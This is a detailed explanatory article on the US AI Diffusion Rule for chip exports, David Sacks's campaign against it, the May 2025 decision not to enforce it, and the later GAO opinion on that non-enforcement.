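# David Sacks's campaign against the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule

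## What the AI Diffusion Rule required, and who David Sacks was

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States export regulation that extended chip licensing to the whole world, with broad exceptions for close allies and quotas for most other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, published it on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. David Sacks, an investor who was about to become President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, later argued that the rule insulted allies and would give China the world market for AI. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but most of the text remained in the regulations until November 2026.

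### Chip controls before 2025

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips running together for months. Many of those chips come from American companies or depend on American technology, so the US government can influence who builds such models by controlling where the chips go.

*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the AI Diffusion Rule, recounts the earlier export controls. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a license to send advanced AI chips, and some of the machines that make them, to China. BIS cited military uses (weapons design, autonomous systems and faster battlefield decisions) and mass surveillance. In October 2023 it extended the chip controls to more countries and began requiring licenses for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed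 state. In December 2024 it added more chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip.

The earlier controls applied to particular destinations and buyers, and BIS considered it dangerous for even small numbers of chips to reach them. The AI Diffusion Rule kept the strict treatment of China and added controls on large quantities of chips going everywhere else.

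### The license requirement and the three tiers

US controls measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). The formula is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula doubles MacTOPS because the industry counts each such step as two operations. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers therefore has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800, which is the main control threshold. Smaller chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 also fell under the rule if they had enough performance per square millimeter. Powerful chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers, such as gaming cards, had a separate exception outside the embargoed countries.

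The rule required a license to export chips over the threshold anywhere in the world. How this requirement worked in practice depended on which of three groups a country belonged to. Lawyers and journalists call these groups Tiers 1, 2 and 3, though the regulation itself uses lists of countries.

Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies there could generally buy chips without a license once they had signed a one-time certification. Signers promised not to pass the chips to outsiders without permission, and not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model.

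Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The law firm Perkins Coie lists them in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. BIS would presume that it should deny any license application for these countries.

Tier 2 included all other countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025). The market research firm TrendForce names India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, and two Gulf states that had become major investors in AI, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS would presume approval of license applications for a Tier 2 country until that country reached its cap, and would then refuse them.

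BIS based a buyer's tier on both its location and where its ultimate parent company had its headquarters. For example, according to *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, from the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, the rule would have limited the Swedish carmaker Volvo's access to chips as if it were Chinese, because the Chinese company Geely owns most of it.

### What a Tier 2 buyer could obtain

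The rule capped each Tier 2 country at 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027. The cap applied to installed chips, so a chip that failed or left the country made room for another. A government could raise its country's cap by up to 100% by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips. The list of countries that had done so is empty in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archive copy of the regulation.

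A separate exception for small orders let any company receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a license, unless it or its parent was in Tier 3. The exporter had to ship directly to the final owner, collect a certification and notify BIS. The limit applied to a whole corporate group, so a buyer could not multiply its allowance through subsidiaries. Since BIS counted only licensed chips against the country cap, these orders appear not to have counted toward it.

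Large buyers could also obtain controlled chips as validated end users, which are data center operators that BIS has approved in advance to receive chips without a license for each shipment. BIS had created this status for data centers in October 2024, and the AI Diffusion Rule split it into two types.

Universal validated end users had to be headquartered in Tier 1. One approval let such a company build data centers anywhere outside Tier 3, but it could put no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside Tier 1 and no more than 7% in any single Tier 2 country. A company headquartered in the United States also had to keep at least half of its computing power there.

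National validated end users could come from any country outside Tier 3, but they needed a separate approval for each country where they operated. Each approval came with its own allocation, which rose from 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. BIS set these figures to keep a company's cluster about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size it expected the most advanced models to need.

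Both kinds of operator had to accept demanding conditions:

- US federal security standards for sensitive cloud systems, with yearly outside certification
- no windows in the core server areas, and either constant guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time
- no dependence on advanced AI chips or networking equipment from Chinese or other Tier 3 companies
- a report to BIS twice a year on where their chips were

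TrendForce reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calculated that the country cap equaled 49,901 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia data center chip that came out in 2022 and still powers some of the largest American AI data centers, according to the Institute for Progress. Dividing the cap of 790 million TPP by 49,901 gives about 15,831 TPP per chip, or roughly 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

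Every figure in the official table for national validated end users divides exactly by 15,825, giving round numbers from 40,000 to 320,000. It looks very much as if BIS chose the allocations by counting H100s and then converted them into TPP.

| Route for a Tier 2 buyer | Limit in TPP | H100 equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small-order exception, per corporate group per year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
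| Country cap, which all licensed buyers share, 2025–2027 | 790 million | about 49,900 |
| Country cap after full government assurances | 1,580 million | about 99,800 |
| National validated end user, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | about 40,000 |
| National validated end user, fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,273 million | about 270,000 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5,064 million | about 320,000 |

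A cloud company in India, for example, could have bought about 1,700 H100s a year under the small-order exception, or about 5,100 over the three years. With licenses it could have bought more, but it would have competed with every other licensed buyer in India for chips under the country's cap of 49,900. As a national validated end user, it could have had 320,000 of its own by 2027, more than six times that cap.

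Those chips would not have counted against India's cap either. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that both kinds of validated end user had allocations separate from the country's. Several national validated end users could operate in one country, each with a full allocation, and universal ones could bring in more chips on top of that. An American company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could have placed up to 70,000 of them in India.

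The country cap, which most summaries of the rule lead with, applied to buyers that could not or would not become validated end users, so it did not limit the total number of chips in a country. It is less clear how much this should have reassured a Tier 2 government. BIS promised to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days where appropriate, but the provisions on national status set no such deadline. They also made eligibility depend on an arrangement between the two governments, which either could cancel.

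The caps counted computing power, so they would have allowed fewer chips as chips became more powerful. A chip with twice the TPP of an H100 would have used twice as much of an allocation. Quarterly increases for national validated end users would have partly offset this, but the country cap would have stayed flat through 2027.

### The control on model weights

The rule also restricted the export of model weights, the numbers inside a trained AI model that determine its behavior. BIS had never controlled weights before. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it and can more easily remove its safeguards.

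The control applied to closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. Exporting their weights to any country required a license, and BIS would presume denial for recipients headquartered outside Tier 1. Tier 1 companies had an exception and could even store weights in Tier 2 countries if the facility met the security standards. The control also covered weights trained abroad on chips subject to US controls.

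Open-weight models were exempt, and so was any closed model less capable than the best open one, since there would be no reason to steal a model weaker than one that was free to download. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved. In January 2025, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The rule placed no new restrictions on ordinary use of AI services. A customer in a Tier 2 country could still query the most advanced American models over the internet and rent chips in an approved data center to run models. But without permission, validated end users could not train a model above the threshold outside Tier 1, or rent out chips to a company from outside Tier 1 to train such a model.

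### What BIS wanted the rule to achieve

The rule's most immediate purpose was to prevent diversion, the movement of chips from an approved buyer or country to a forbidden one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited credible public reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no license was required. It considered the danger even greater for model weights, which a thief can copy and send anywhere instantly. A worldwide license requirement would let officials see where chips were going and step in when a sale looked suspicious. BIS thought there was some risk even with a vetted buyer in an allied country.

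BIS's larger aim was to have the most powerful AI systems built in places with a low risk of theft or misuse, so it wanted the biggest clusters of chips there. In practice, that meant the United States and Tier 1. It argued that a delay before the newest capabilities spread further would give governments and developers time to understand the risks of each generation of models and prepare safeguards. It also accepted that American developers might need large clusters abroad to stay ahead, which helps explain why the location limits were percentages rather than bans.

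The caps also gave BIS leverage. BIS wrote that they would "encourage such entities to meet the conditions" for validated status. Governments had a similar incentive, because giving security assurances could double their country's cap. BIS asked applicants for licenses above the cap to name the foreign officials it should negotiate with.

The rule took legal effect on 13 January 2025, two days before its formal publication. Companies could use the new license exceptions immediately, but exporters did not have to comply with the new requirements until 15 May 2025, which was also the deadline for public comments. The incoming administration therefore had almost four months to decide what to do before the requirements applied. The most demanding data center security standards were to follow on 15 January 2026.

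### David Sacks

Before joining the White House, David Sacks co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures and co-hosted *All-In*, a podcast on technology and politics. Trump chose him as "AI and crypto czar", an informal title, in December 2024. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar*, he was to be a special government employee, a temporary status that allows at most 130 days of work a year. He did not have to sell or publicly disclose his assets, but he did have to stay out of matters that could affect them. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*, which is critical of him, lists the defense contractor Anduril and the AI coding company Replit among Craft's investments. Sacks did not serve his days consecutively, and he held the post until March 2026, when he became co-chair of the president's council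 of advisers on science and technology, as Mitchell reported in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (2026). He advised the president but had no power to issue or repeal export rules. The Commerce Department's BIS had issued the AI Diffusion Rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so Sacks could press for its repeal, but the department would have to carry it out.

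## Sacks's arguments against the rule, and the replies

Sacks could not repeal the rule himself, but he argued against it in posts on X, in speeches and on *All-In*, though not right away. In the *All-In* episode *Trump's First Week*, posted on 25 January 2025, he explained Trump's executive orders and attacked Biden's order on AI as a hundred pages of burdensome regulation. He did not mention the AI Diffusion Rule, which was then ten days old. He also said that he could not shape policy until he had finished the government's ethics process.

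Others objected sooner. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said at a May 2025 hearing that he had opposed the rule for months and that it would have handed key markets to China, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. By then Sacks was saying much the same. "To win the AI race, the AI diffusion rule must go," he wrote on X, as quoted in *AI Diffusion Rule Must Go, Trump Administration Says* (Klimasinska, 2025).

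Sacks supported keeping the most powerful chips from China but objected to restricting everyone else. In the All-In Podcast episode *Bond crisis looming?*, from late May 2025, he defended the controls on China because the chips have military as well as civilian uses. On this he disagreed with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who, by Sacks's account, opposed all export controls.

### Market share

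Sacks drew his main argument from Silicon Valley. In the same episode, he said that whoever builds the largest ecosystem, with the most partners and the biggest app store, wins a technology battle. He wanted other countries to build their data centers on American chips and become locked in before China could catch up. He argued that countries unable to buy American chips would buy from Huawei, the Chinese company that designs the Ascend line of AI chips, and run models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek on them, and that this combination would become the standard.

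Sacks told an Amazon cloud conference in Washington on 10 June 2025 that if American technology made up, say, 80 percent of the world's computing power for AI in five years, "that's winning in my view," according to MeriTalk.

The rule did not restrict a good part of this ecosystem. A software company in Brazil could have kept building products on American models over the internet, and an American cloud company with universal validated status could have opened data centers there. Lock-in is more plausible for chips, since software tuned for Nvidia's chips takes work to move to Huawei's. But here the rule supported Sacks's goal, because validated end users could not depend on advanced Chinese AI chips. A Tier 2 company that wanted a large allocation therefore had to do without Huawei.

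Buyers who hit a cap could have turned to Huawei only if Huawei had chips to spare. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and was one of Sacks's most persistent critics, thought it did not. In *America Makes AI Chip Diffusion Deal with UAE and KSA* (2025), he argued that China already had an acute shortage and was making as many AI chips as it could, so every chip it shipped to the Gulf would leave one fewer at home. He reported that SemiAnalysis, which defended the Gulf chip deals, also believed that China could not offer similar quantities or quality and might have nothing to sell.

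Sacks conceded part of this. On the All-In Podcast, he said that China still had limits on how many chips it could produce, and he gave no figure for how many Huawei could export. He cited Malaysia, where a plan for a data center with Huawei chips and DeepSeek models had become public that week before the Malaysians backed away from it. Sacks thought they were afraid of trouble with Washington. If he was right, the episode shows that some governments were interested in Chinese chips, and that American pressure could deter them even when the chips were on offer.

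So the argument was weak as a description of 2025, and it depended on a forecast that Huawei could expand fast enough to supply foreign data centers by 2027. In that case, the caps would have given Huawei an opening. Otherwise, most buyers who reached their limit would have had fewer chips.

Critics also disagreed with Sacks about what winning meant. Mowshowitz, who owned Nvidia stock, thought the important question was who would own and use the computing power, and that chip market share mattered mainly to Nvidia's shareholders. An American chip in a data center owned by an Abu Dhabi company counts toward Sacks's 80 percent, even though that company decides how to use it.

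This disagreement depends partly on whether American technology companies are limited by the supply of chips or by money and electricity. Mowshowitz assumed that the supply of advanced American chips was more or less fixed and that these companies could afford all of them, so every chip sold abroad was one that an American company would otherwise have used. He accepted that the Gulf's offer of money and electricity would be worth much more if American companies were going to run short of either.

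Sacks also addressed ownership, saying in the same June speech that the United States needed the most computing power and ideally a large lead over China. That goal is compatible with a larger American market share as long as chips are plentiful. When chips are scarce, selling more of them abroad can raise America's market share but leave Americans with less computing power.

### Allies

Sacks's second complaint was that the rule treated friendly countries with suspicion. In Riyadh on 13 May 2025, he said that the policy behind it was meant to keep advanced chips from "countries of concern" and was never meant to cover friends, allies and strategic partners, Maccioni, Saba and colleagues reported for Reuters. The German broadcaster DW quotes him as writing on X, "If we reject them, we will drive them into China's arms." On television on 20 May, he warned of a "Huawei Belt and Road", a reference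 to China's program of building infrastructure abroad, according to Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*.

Sacks had a point about the country list. Of NATO's 32 members, 19 were in Tier 2, including Poland, Portugal, Greece and the three Baltic states. The United States had promised to defend Poland but would have capped Poland's chip purchases, while Ireland, which is not in NATO, would have faced no cap.

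Some supporters of strict controls on China agreed that the rule went too far here. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, regretted that the administration had no clear replacement for the rule, but its *Trump Administration Discards Proposed Framework for Preventing Diversion of AI Tech* (2025) conceded that the rule's rigidity would have held back allies and partners that wanted their own AI industries. But BIS could have fixed much of this by moving countries into Tier 1 while keeping the caps for everyone else.

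Sacks rarely talked about Poland or Portugal. His examples were nearly always Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where the case is harder to make. At an energy and AI summit in Pennsylvania in July 2025 he pointed out that the United States already had hostile relations with Iran, on one side of the Persian Gulf. What he asked next gave Combs the title of *'Do we have to alienate everybody?'*

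Some of the alienation Sacks described came from a requirement that predated the AI Diffusion Rule by 15 months. On the All-In Podcast, he complained that since October 2023 every AI chip shipment to the Gulf had needed its own license, which had kept the region waiting. The Diffusion Rule was looser for small buyers such as a Saudi start-up, which could have used the small-order exception.

Critics doubted that supplying chips would secure other countries' loyalty. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, warned against handing control of a strategic technology to countries whose interests only partly match America's. Fast Company's *Can Trump's AI diplomacy succeed or is it doomed to fail* (2025) quoted Sacks's claim that his approach "boxes China out of the Middle East" and replied that no quantity of chips would win the Gulf states over. The Center on Global Energy Policy's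 *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift* expected the Gulf agreements to shift the global balance of power in AI, but said it was not yet clear in whose favor.

Mowshowitz moved slightly toward Sacks on this. He did not consider the Gulf monarchies reliable allies, but after a week of discussion he thought they were probably more strategically important than he had realized. He stressed that geopolitics was not his specialty.

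The threat of defection also depends on the market-share argument. Sacks himself said that the Gulf states wanted to be aligned with the United States. If they preferred American chips and China had few to offer, Washington could have asked for a good deal in return for access. Mowshowitz reports that Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter ChinaTalk, objected to the Gulf agreements on the grounds that the United States could have held out for more control. Nobody can check how Tier 2 governments would have reacted to the caps, because the caps never applied in practice.

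### Bureaucracy

Sacks also saw the rule as an example of how Washington thinks. In the June speech that MeriTalk covered, he said that it had created a "huge global regulatory regime" for chips and had made "diffusion" a dirty word when diffusion is how technology companies win. CFR's *Trump's AI Gamble* quotes him as saying, "Washington wants to control things, the bureaucracy wants to control things." He liked to mention the rule's length, which he put at 200 pages.

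What different buyers would have had to do shows the rule's burden better than its page count does, because American agencies publish a long explanation along with the text of a new regulation.

Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* says that buyers in Tier 1 faced "virtually no restriction" on obtaining advanced chips. A university in Chile that wanted 500 H100s would not have needed a license either, because its order was small enough for an exception.

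By contrast, a Chilean cloud company that wanted 50,000 chips would have had to either apply for licenses and compete for room under the national cap, or seek validated status. Validated status required meeting BIS's security and reporting conditions and waiting for the two governments to reach an arrangement.

Sacks was right that the license requirement was worldwide, but the exceptions would have spared most ordinary buyers from needing a license. The heavy paperwork would have fallen on large data centers outside Tier 1, the kind the Gulf states wanted to build. Sellers would also have had some paperwork, because they would have had to look into a customer's corporate group before using an exception.

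The Commerce Department took Sacks's side. A spokesperson for BIS, which had written the rule under Biden, called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". But a simpler rule could still be harder on buyers. The possible replacements that Jenner & Block listed included a stricter worldwide licensing system without tiers and an end to the exception for small orders.

### Smuggling and remote access

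The rule's defenders said it would stop chips from reaching China through third countries. Sacks thought they had invented most of the problem. In Riyadh he said that there was no such risk "with a friend like Saudi Arabia" and that people misunderstood diversion in general. On the All-In Podcast he argued that nobody could carry off Nvidia's NVL72, a server cabinet he described as eight feet tall and 3,600 pounds, like a diamond in a briefcase. He added that an inspector could visit the data center and count the servers. Combs reports that he repeated both points in Pennsylvania in July.

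He added that the Gulf states had no motive. They earned huge sums from oil and gas, and they wanted the chips for themselves.

Sacks also responded to the worry that China would copy the technology. He said China already had at least one of everything in such a data center, and that studying a finished chip does not reveal the hundreds or thousands of manufacturing steps behind it. That is a good reply to fears about reverse engineering, but it does not address the theft of model weights.

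Sacks was more cautious when asked on Fox Business whether the Gulf deals might give China a back door. He said this was "certainly a concern that we have to take seriously", but that the deals had extensive security requirements.

The comparison with diamonds works best for Nvidia's largest product. Nvidia also sold H100s in eight-chip servers and as single cards that plug into an ordinary server, and the AI Diffusion Rule covered those too. Chips can also be diverted without anyone sneaking a cabinet out of a building. A Chinese company can buy through a foreign subsidiary, as BIS had feared, and a dealer who resells a shipment before it reaches any data center can use ordinary freight. The wealth of Gulf governments does not stop dealers in the other hundred or so Tier 2 countries from diverting chips.

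Mowshowitz wrote that counting servers would not be enough, because an operator could remove the real chips and leave dummies in the racks. He hoped nobody working seriously on the agreements believed otherwise. He asked OpenAI's o3 model how many chips would go missing from a data center of the Emirati company G42 if inspectors only counted servers, and it estimated 5 to 50 percent. G42 was to receive a fifth of the chips in the Emirates deal, so even with no losses elsewhere, 1 to 10 percent of the total would go missing. The calculation mainly shows how much depends on the quality of inspections, since a chatbot's guess is not evidence about smuggling.

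Inspectors also need permission to enter. The AI Diffusion Rule would have secured some oversight by attaching reporting and security conditions to validated status. Sacks's proposal was therefore closer to the rule than he suggested. Without the rule, the US government had to obtain the same access another way, such as through agreements with individual governments.

Sacks's argument left out remote access. A Chinese company can use the computing power of chips in a foreign data center by renting them, and an inspector counting the servers would find none missing. Mowshowitz considered this much more likely than physical theft. In his essay, which the newsletter ChinaTalk republished as *About That AI Middle East Deal*, he wrote that the rule was meant to protect both the chips and remote access to them. The rule partly addressed remote access by limiting whom operators could rent to for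 training the largest models.

Sacks could have answered that American companies would own and run at least 80 percent of the chips under the Gulf framework he announced. That would help only if someone also controlled whom those companies rented to. FDD expected that without the rule, China would exploit existing gaps in American controls. In November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on remote use after suspicions that a Singapore company had sold Chinese customers remote access to chips, as McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*.

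### Effective altruism and the motive for the rule

Sacks gave two explanations for why the Biden administration had written the rule. In late May 2025 he blamed ignorance. He said that about half a dozen powerful staff members, nearly all of them lawyers, had controlled AI policy, and that none had worked in Silicon Valley or understood what a technology platform was. A week later, in All-In Podcast's *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside, US Steel*, posted on 31 May, he blamed ideology. He said the rule came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Part of the movement concentrates on catastrophic risks from AI. According to Sacks, the rule's real aim was "global compute governance", meaning national and then international control of the chips that AI needs. He said its supporters feared the spread of AI and had rebranded themselves as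 China hawks to win over Republicans.

His evidence was a set of connections between people:

- Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, funded Open Philanthropy, which gave money to many groups concerned with AI risk.
- Holden Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy, was married to a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.
- Tarun Chhabra, whom Sacks called probably the most powerful Biden official on AI, had gone to work for Anthropic.
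- So had Elizabeth Kelly, the founding director of the government's AI Safety Institute.

The connections are real, but they are weak evidence about the rule. Chhabra and Kelly joined Anthropic after leaving government, which reveals little about their motives in office, and Kelly's institute did not write export controls. Sacks also pointed out that advocates of compute governance wanted to regulate access to chips and that the rule did so. But the US government had been restricting chip exports since 2022 for military reasons, and someone who cared only about China could have arrived at the same policy.

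The text of the rule partly supports him. BIS wanted time to prepare safeguards, which has more to do with the dangers of AI itself than with China, but this was one of several aims. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the rule as an attempt to balance control over advanced technology, promotion of American products and leverage in negotiations with other countries.

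Later in the episode Sacks said that the rule would not have prevented the existential risks feared from AI. He accepted that these risks were real but thought a Chinese victory in AI was much more likely, suggesting a chance of perhaps 30 percent. If the rule was so badly suited to preventing an AI catastrophe, there is reason to doubt that this was its main purpose.

Mowshowitz had already replied to an earlier version of the charge. He wrote that Sacks gave the impression that every China hawk who disagreed with him was secretly an effective altruist and an enemy of technology, when many hawks had publicly explained their doubts about the Gulf deals and some worked in the White House. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies is a better counterexample than Mowshowitz, who does believe that advanced AI could kill everyone. Its argument for closing the gaps that the rule would have covered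 was about keeping American chips out of Chinese hands.

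## How the rule was halted in May 2025, and Sacks's part in it

Sacks's best-known attack on the AI Diffusion Rule, his post that it "must go", came after the press had reported that the rule would be dropped. By then, officials had been reworking it for weeks, and chip companies had been complaining about it since January.

### From the first leaks to the compliance date

At the end of April 2025, Freifeld reported for Reuters in *Trump officials eye changes to Biden era AI chip export rules* that the administration might abolish the three tiers and was considering replacing them with a worldwide licensing system with agreements between governments. One of her sources said this would make it easier to use American chips as leverage in other negotiations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already said in March that he wanted to include export controls in trade talks. Officials were also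 considering a stricter limit on small orders that don't need a license, lowering it from about 1,700 H100s to 500.

On 7 May, Lai and Hawkins reported for Bloomberg in *Trump to rescind global chip curbs, prep new AI restrictions* that the administration would not enforce the rule at all when companies were due to start complying on 15 May. The repeal was not yet final, and the replacement was still taking shape. Axios reported in *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* (2025) that new guidance would follow within a few months.

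Sacks posted on 8 May, according to *How the United States Can Win the Global Tech Race* (2025), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS. Klimasinska reported the post the next morning and linked to Bloomberg's earlier story about the plan. The post therefore cannot have prompted the plan, although Sacks may have been making the same argument in private for some time.

BIS then published its announcement in two versions, neither of which repealed the rule. A PDF dated 12 May said the Commerce Department had "initiated" a rescission, while a web page dated 13 May said it had "announced" one.

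Also on 13 May, as President Trump began a tour of the Gulf, Sacks told an investment forum in Riyadh that the administration "has just announced that we will be rescinding" the rule, Maccioni and colleagues reported. The compliance date passed two days later, and BIS did not enforce the new requirements.

### What the announcement did in law

In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, had told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. BIS said it would later publish a regulation to formalize the repeal and would at some point issue a replacement. The same day, it published guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, on the use of American chips for Chinese AI models, and on diversion.

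An agency cannot repeal a regulation by press release, so the license requirements, the caps and the control on model weights would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until BIS published a new rule. A company that shipped 10,000 H100s to Poland in June 2025 still needed a license under the rule, but BIS had said it would not enforce that requirement.

This left exporters with some risk. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the government has five years to bring a case under the export control law. The firm advised companies to keep checking their sales against the AI Diffusion Rule even though BIS was not enforcing it.

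### The Government Accountability Office decision

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, challenged the arrangement on 19 November 2025. She asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the announcement fell under the Congressional Review Act. This 1996 law requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to reject the rule.

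Commerce replied on 30 January 2026 that the press release was not a rule because it was not a final action. It relied on a test from a 2018 court case, *Soundboard Association v. FTC*, under which an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. Commerce said it had used the press release only to begin the repeal process and to tell the public how it would exercise its discretion in the meantime.

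GAO's decision of 12 May 2026, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, rejected the test. GAO wrote that courts use it to decide when someone may sue an agency, which is a separate question from when Congress may review a rule. But GAO still distinguished between interim steps and final decisions, and so treated the two parts of the announcement differently.

It agreed with Commerce that there was no repeal for Congress to review yet, because the department had taken none of the steps needed to remove the rule.

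However, Commerce had already put its non-enforcement policy into effect, without presenting it as a draft or asking for comments. The policy applied to every exporter from then on and reversed what the agency had been about to do, so it met the legal definition of a rule.

Commerce could also argue that the halt was exempt from the Act, which does not cover rules about an agency's own procedures if they do not substantially affect outsiders. In 2018, GAO applied this exemption to the Justice Department's "zero-tolerance" policy of prosecuting people who crossed the border illegally. That policy had not changed people's duties under immigration law, and Commerce could argue that chip exporters' duties had not changed either, since the AI Diffusion Rule was still law.

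GAO answered that Commerce was acting as though the rule no longer existed, so the duties it created had no practical effect. In 2024 GAO had exempted a 12-month grace period for student loans because payments remained due, interest kept accruing and the penalties would return. Commerce, by contrast, had set no date for enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. It had also told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made the policy hard to describe as internal procedure.

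GAO concluded that Commerce had to submit the announcement to Congress before the non-enforcement policy could take effect. BIS had been applying the policy for a year by the time GAO reached that conclusion.

Little came of the opinion. Warren had it printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on 18 May. Pillsbury reported that BIS had not sent the announcement to Congress and had not said whether it would. GAO cannot force an agency to comply. Congress could have canceled the non-enforcement policy by passing a resolution, but only if Trump signed it or Congress overrode his veto.

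### Who else wanted the rule gone

Nvidia had fought the caps since the last weeks of the Biden administration and wanted BIS to repeal the whole rule. Lai and Hawkins explained that Oracle was planning a large data center expansion in Malaysia that would have exceeded the limits. Ken Glueck, Oracle's executive vice president, told Freifeld that the tiers made no sense because Israel and Yemen were in the same one.

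Microsoft asked for less deregulation than Nvidia did. At a Senate hearing on 8 May, its president, Brad Smith, said that by imposing the country caps, the United States had told 120 nations they could not count on American suppliers. But he supported the controls that keep chips from being diverted to China, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic, by contrast, warned against lenient export rules. BIS stopped enforcing both the caps and the rule's new security conditions, which gave Nvidia what it wanted and went further than Microsoft had asked.

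The opposition in Congress was partly bipartisan. Senator Ted Cruz told the same hearing that he and the committee's senior Democrat had jointly urged the Biden administration not to adopt the rule. In mid-April, seven Republican senators had asked Lutnick in a letter to withdraw the rule. They warned that Tier 2 buyers would turn to "unregulated cheap substitutes" from China, which was also Sacks's main argument.

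Axios reported that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also lobbied hard. The Emirates had pledged to invest up to $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and Lai and Hawkins wrote that this pledge had shifted the discussion in the Emirates' favor. Trump was due to visit the region from 13 to 16 May and might announce work on a chip agreement during the trip. He landed in Abu Dhabi on 15 May, the day companies were supposed to start complying with the caps.

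At the time, the Carnegie Endowment saw repeal as a reasonable short-term response to pressure, mainly from American companies that wanted foreign markets. It warned that officials might find they had moved the problems the rule was meant to address without solving them.

### How much was Sacks's doing

Sacks could take the companies' arguments into the White House, but he had no legal power over the rule. The export control law gives that power to the president and directs him to use it mainly through Commerce. Kessler ordered the halt, and GAO found that Commerce had exercised its own statutory authority and had not simply passed on a presidential decision. The finding establishes who was legally responsible for the halt, but not who persuaded officials to make it.

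The first reports of the plan do not support Sacks's claim to credit. Neither Lai and Hawkins nor Axios mentioned him when they explained why the rule was being dropped. He said "we" in Riyadh, but any White House official might have used the word.

Later reporting on internal discussions provides better evidence. In the New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), five people with knowledge of those discussions said that Sacks had opposed rules that would have made it difficult for foreign companies to buy American chips for data centers abroad. The passage does not name the AI Diffusion Rule, but the description fits it closely. The article also says that Sacks worked to remove Biden-era limits on foreign sales by Nvidia and other chip companies before he flew to the Gulf in May.

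Staff changes at the National Security Council had strengthened Sacks's position. In early April, Trump fired six council staff members on the recommendation of the activist Laura Loomer. One was David Feith, who had been pushing for tighter limits on chip sales to the Emirates. The New York Times' *5 Takeaways From The Times’s Investigation Into 2 Giant Deals Involving Trump* (2025) reported that Sacks then became a key figure in the chip negotiations. The Atlantic's *The Venture-Capital Populist* (2026) adds that the council's technology directorate was eliminated soon afterwards, which made Sacks the loudest voice on technology policy.

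Other officials resisted, although the dispute that reporters uncovered was about the Gulf deals and what should replace the rule. In a Bloomberg report that NDTV republished, based on interviews with nearly a dozen people, senior officials wanted binding safeguards before the United States announced any deals. Some doubted that it should send so many chips abroad at all. They were also worried about Sacks's positions in the talks:

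- He was open to the Emirates hosting a factory owned by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips.
- He suggested evaluating a Saudi idea to put American chips in buildings with Huawei hardware, after the American delegation had rejected it. Some colleagues took this as a technical question, while others thought he was disregarding the security concern.
- He wanted to steer the drafting of the Emirates deal's security terms, which several colleagues opposed.

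Neither the factory nor the Huawei idea was part of the agreements at that point. Sacks did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

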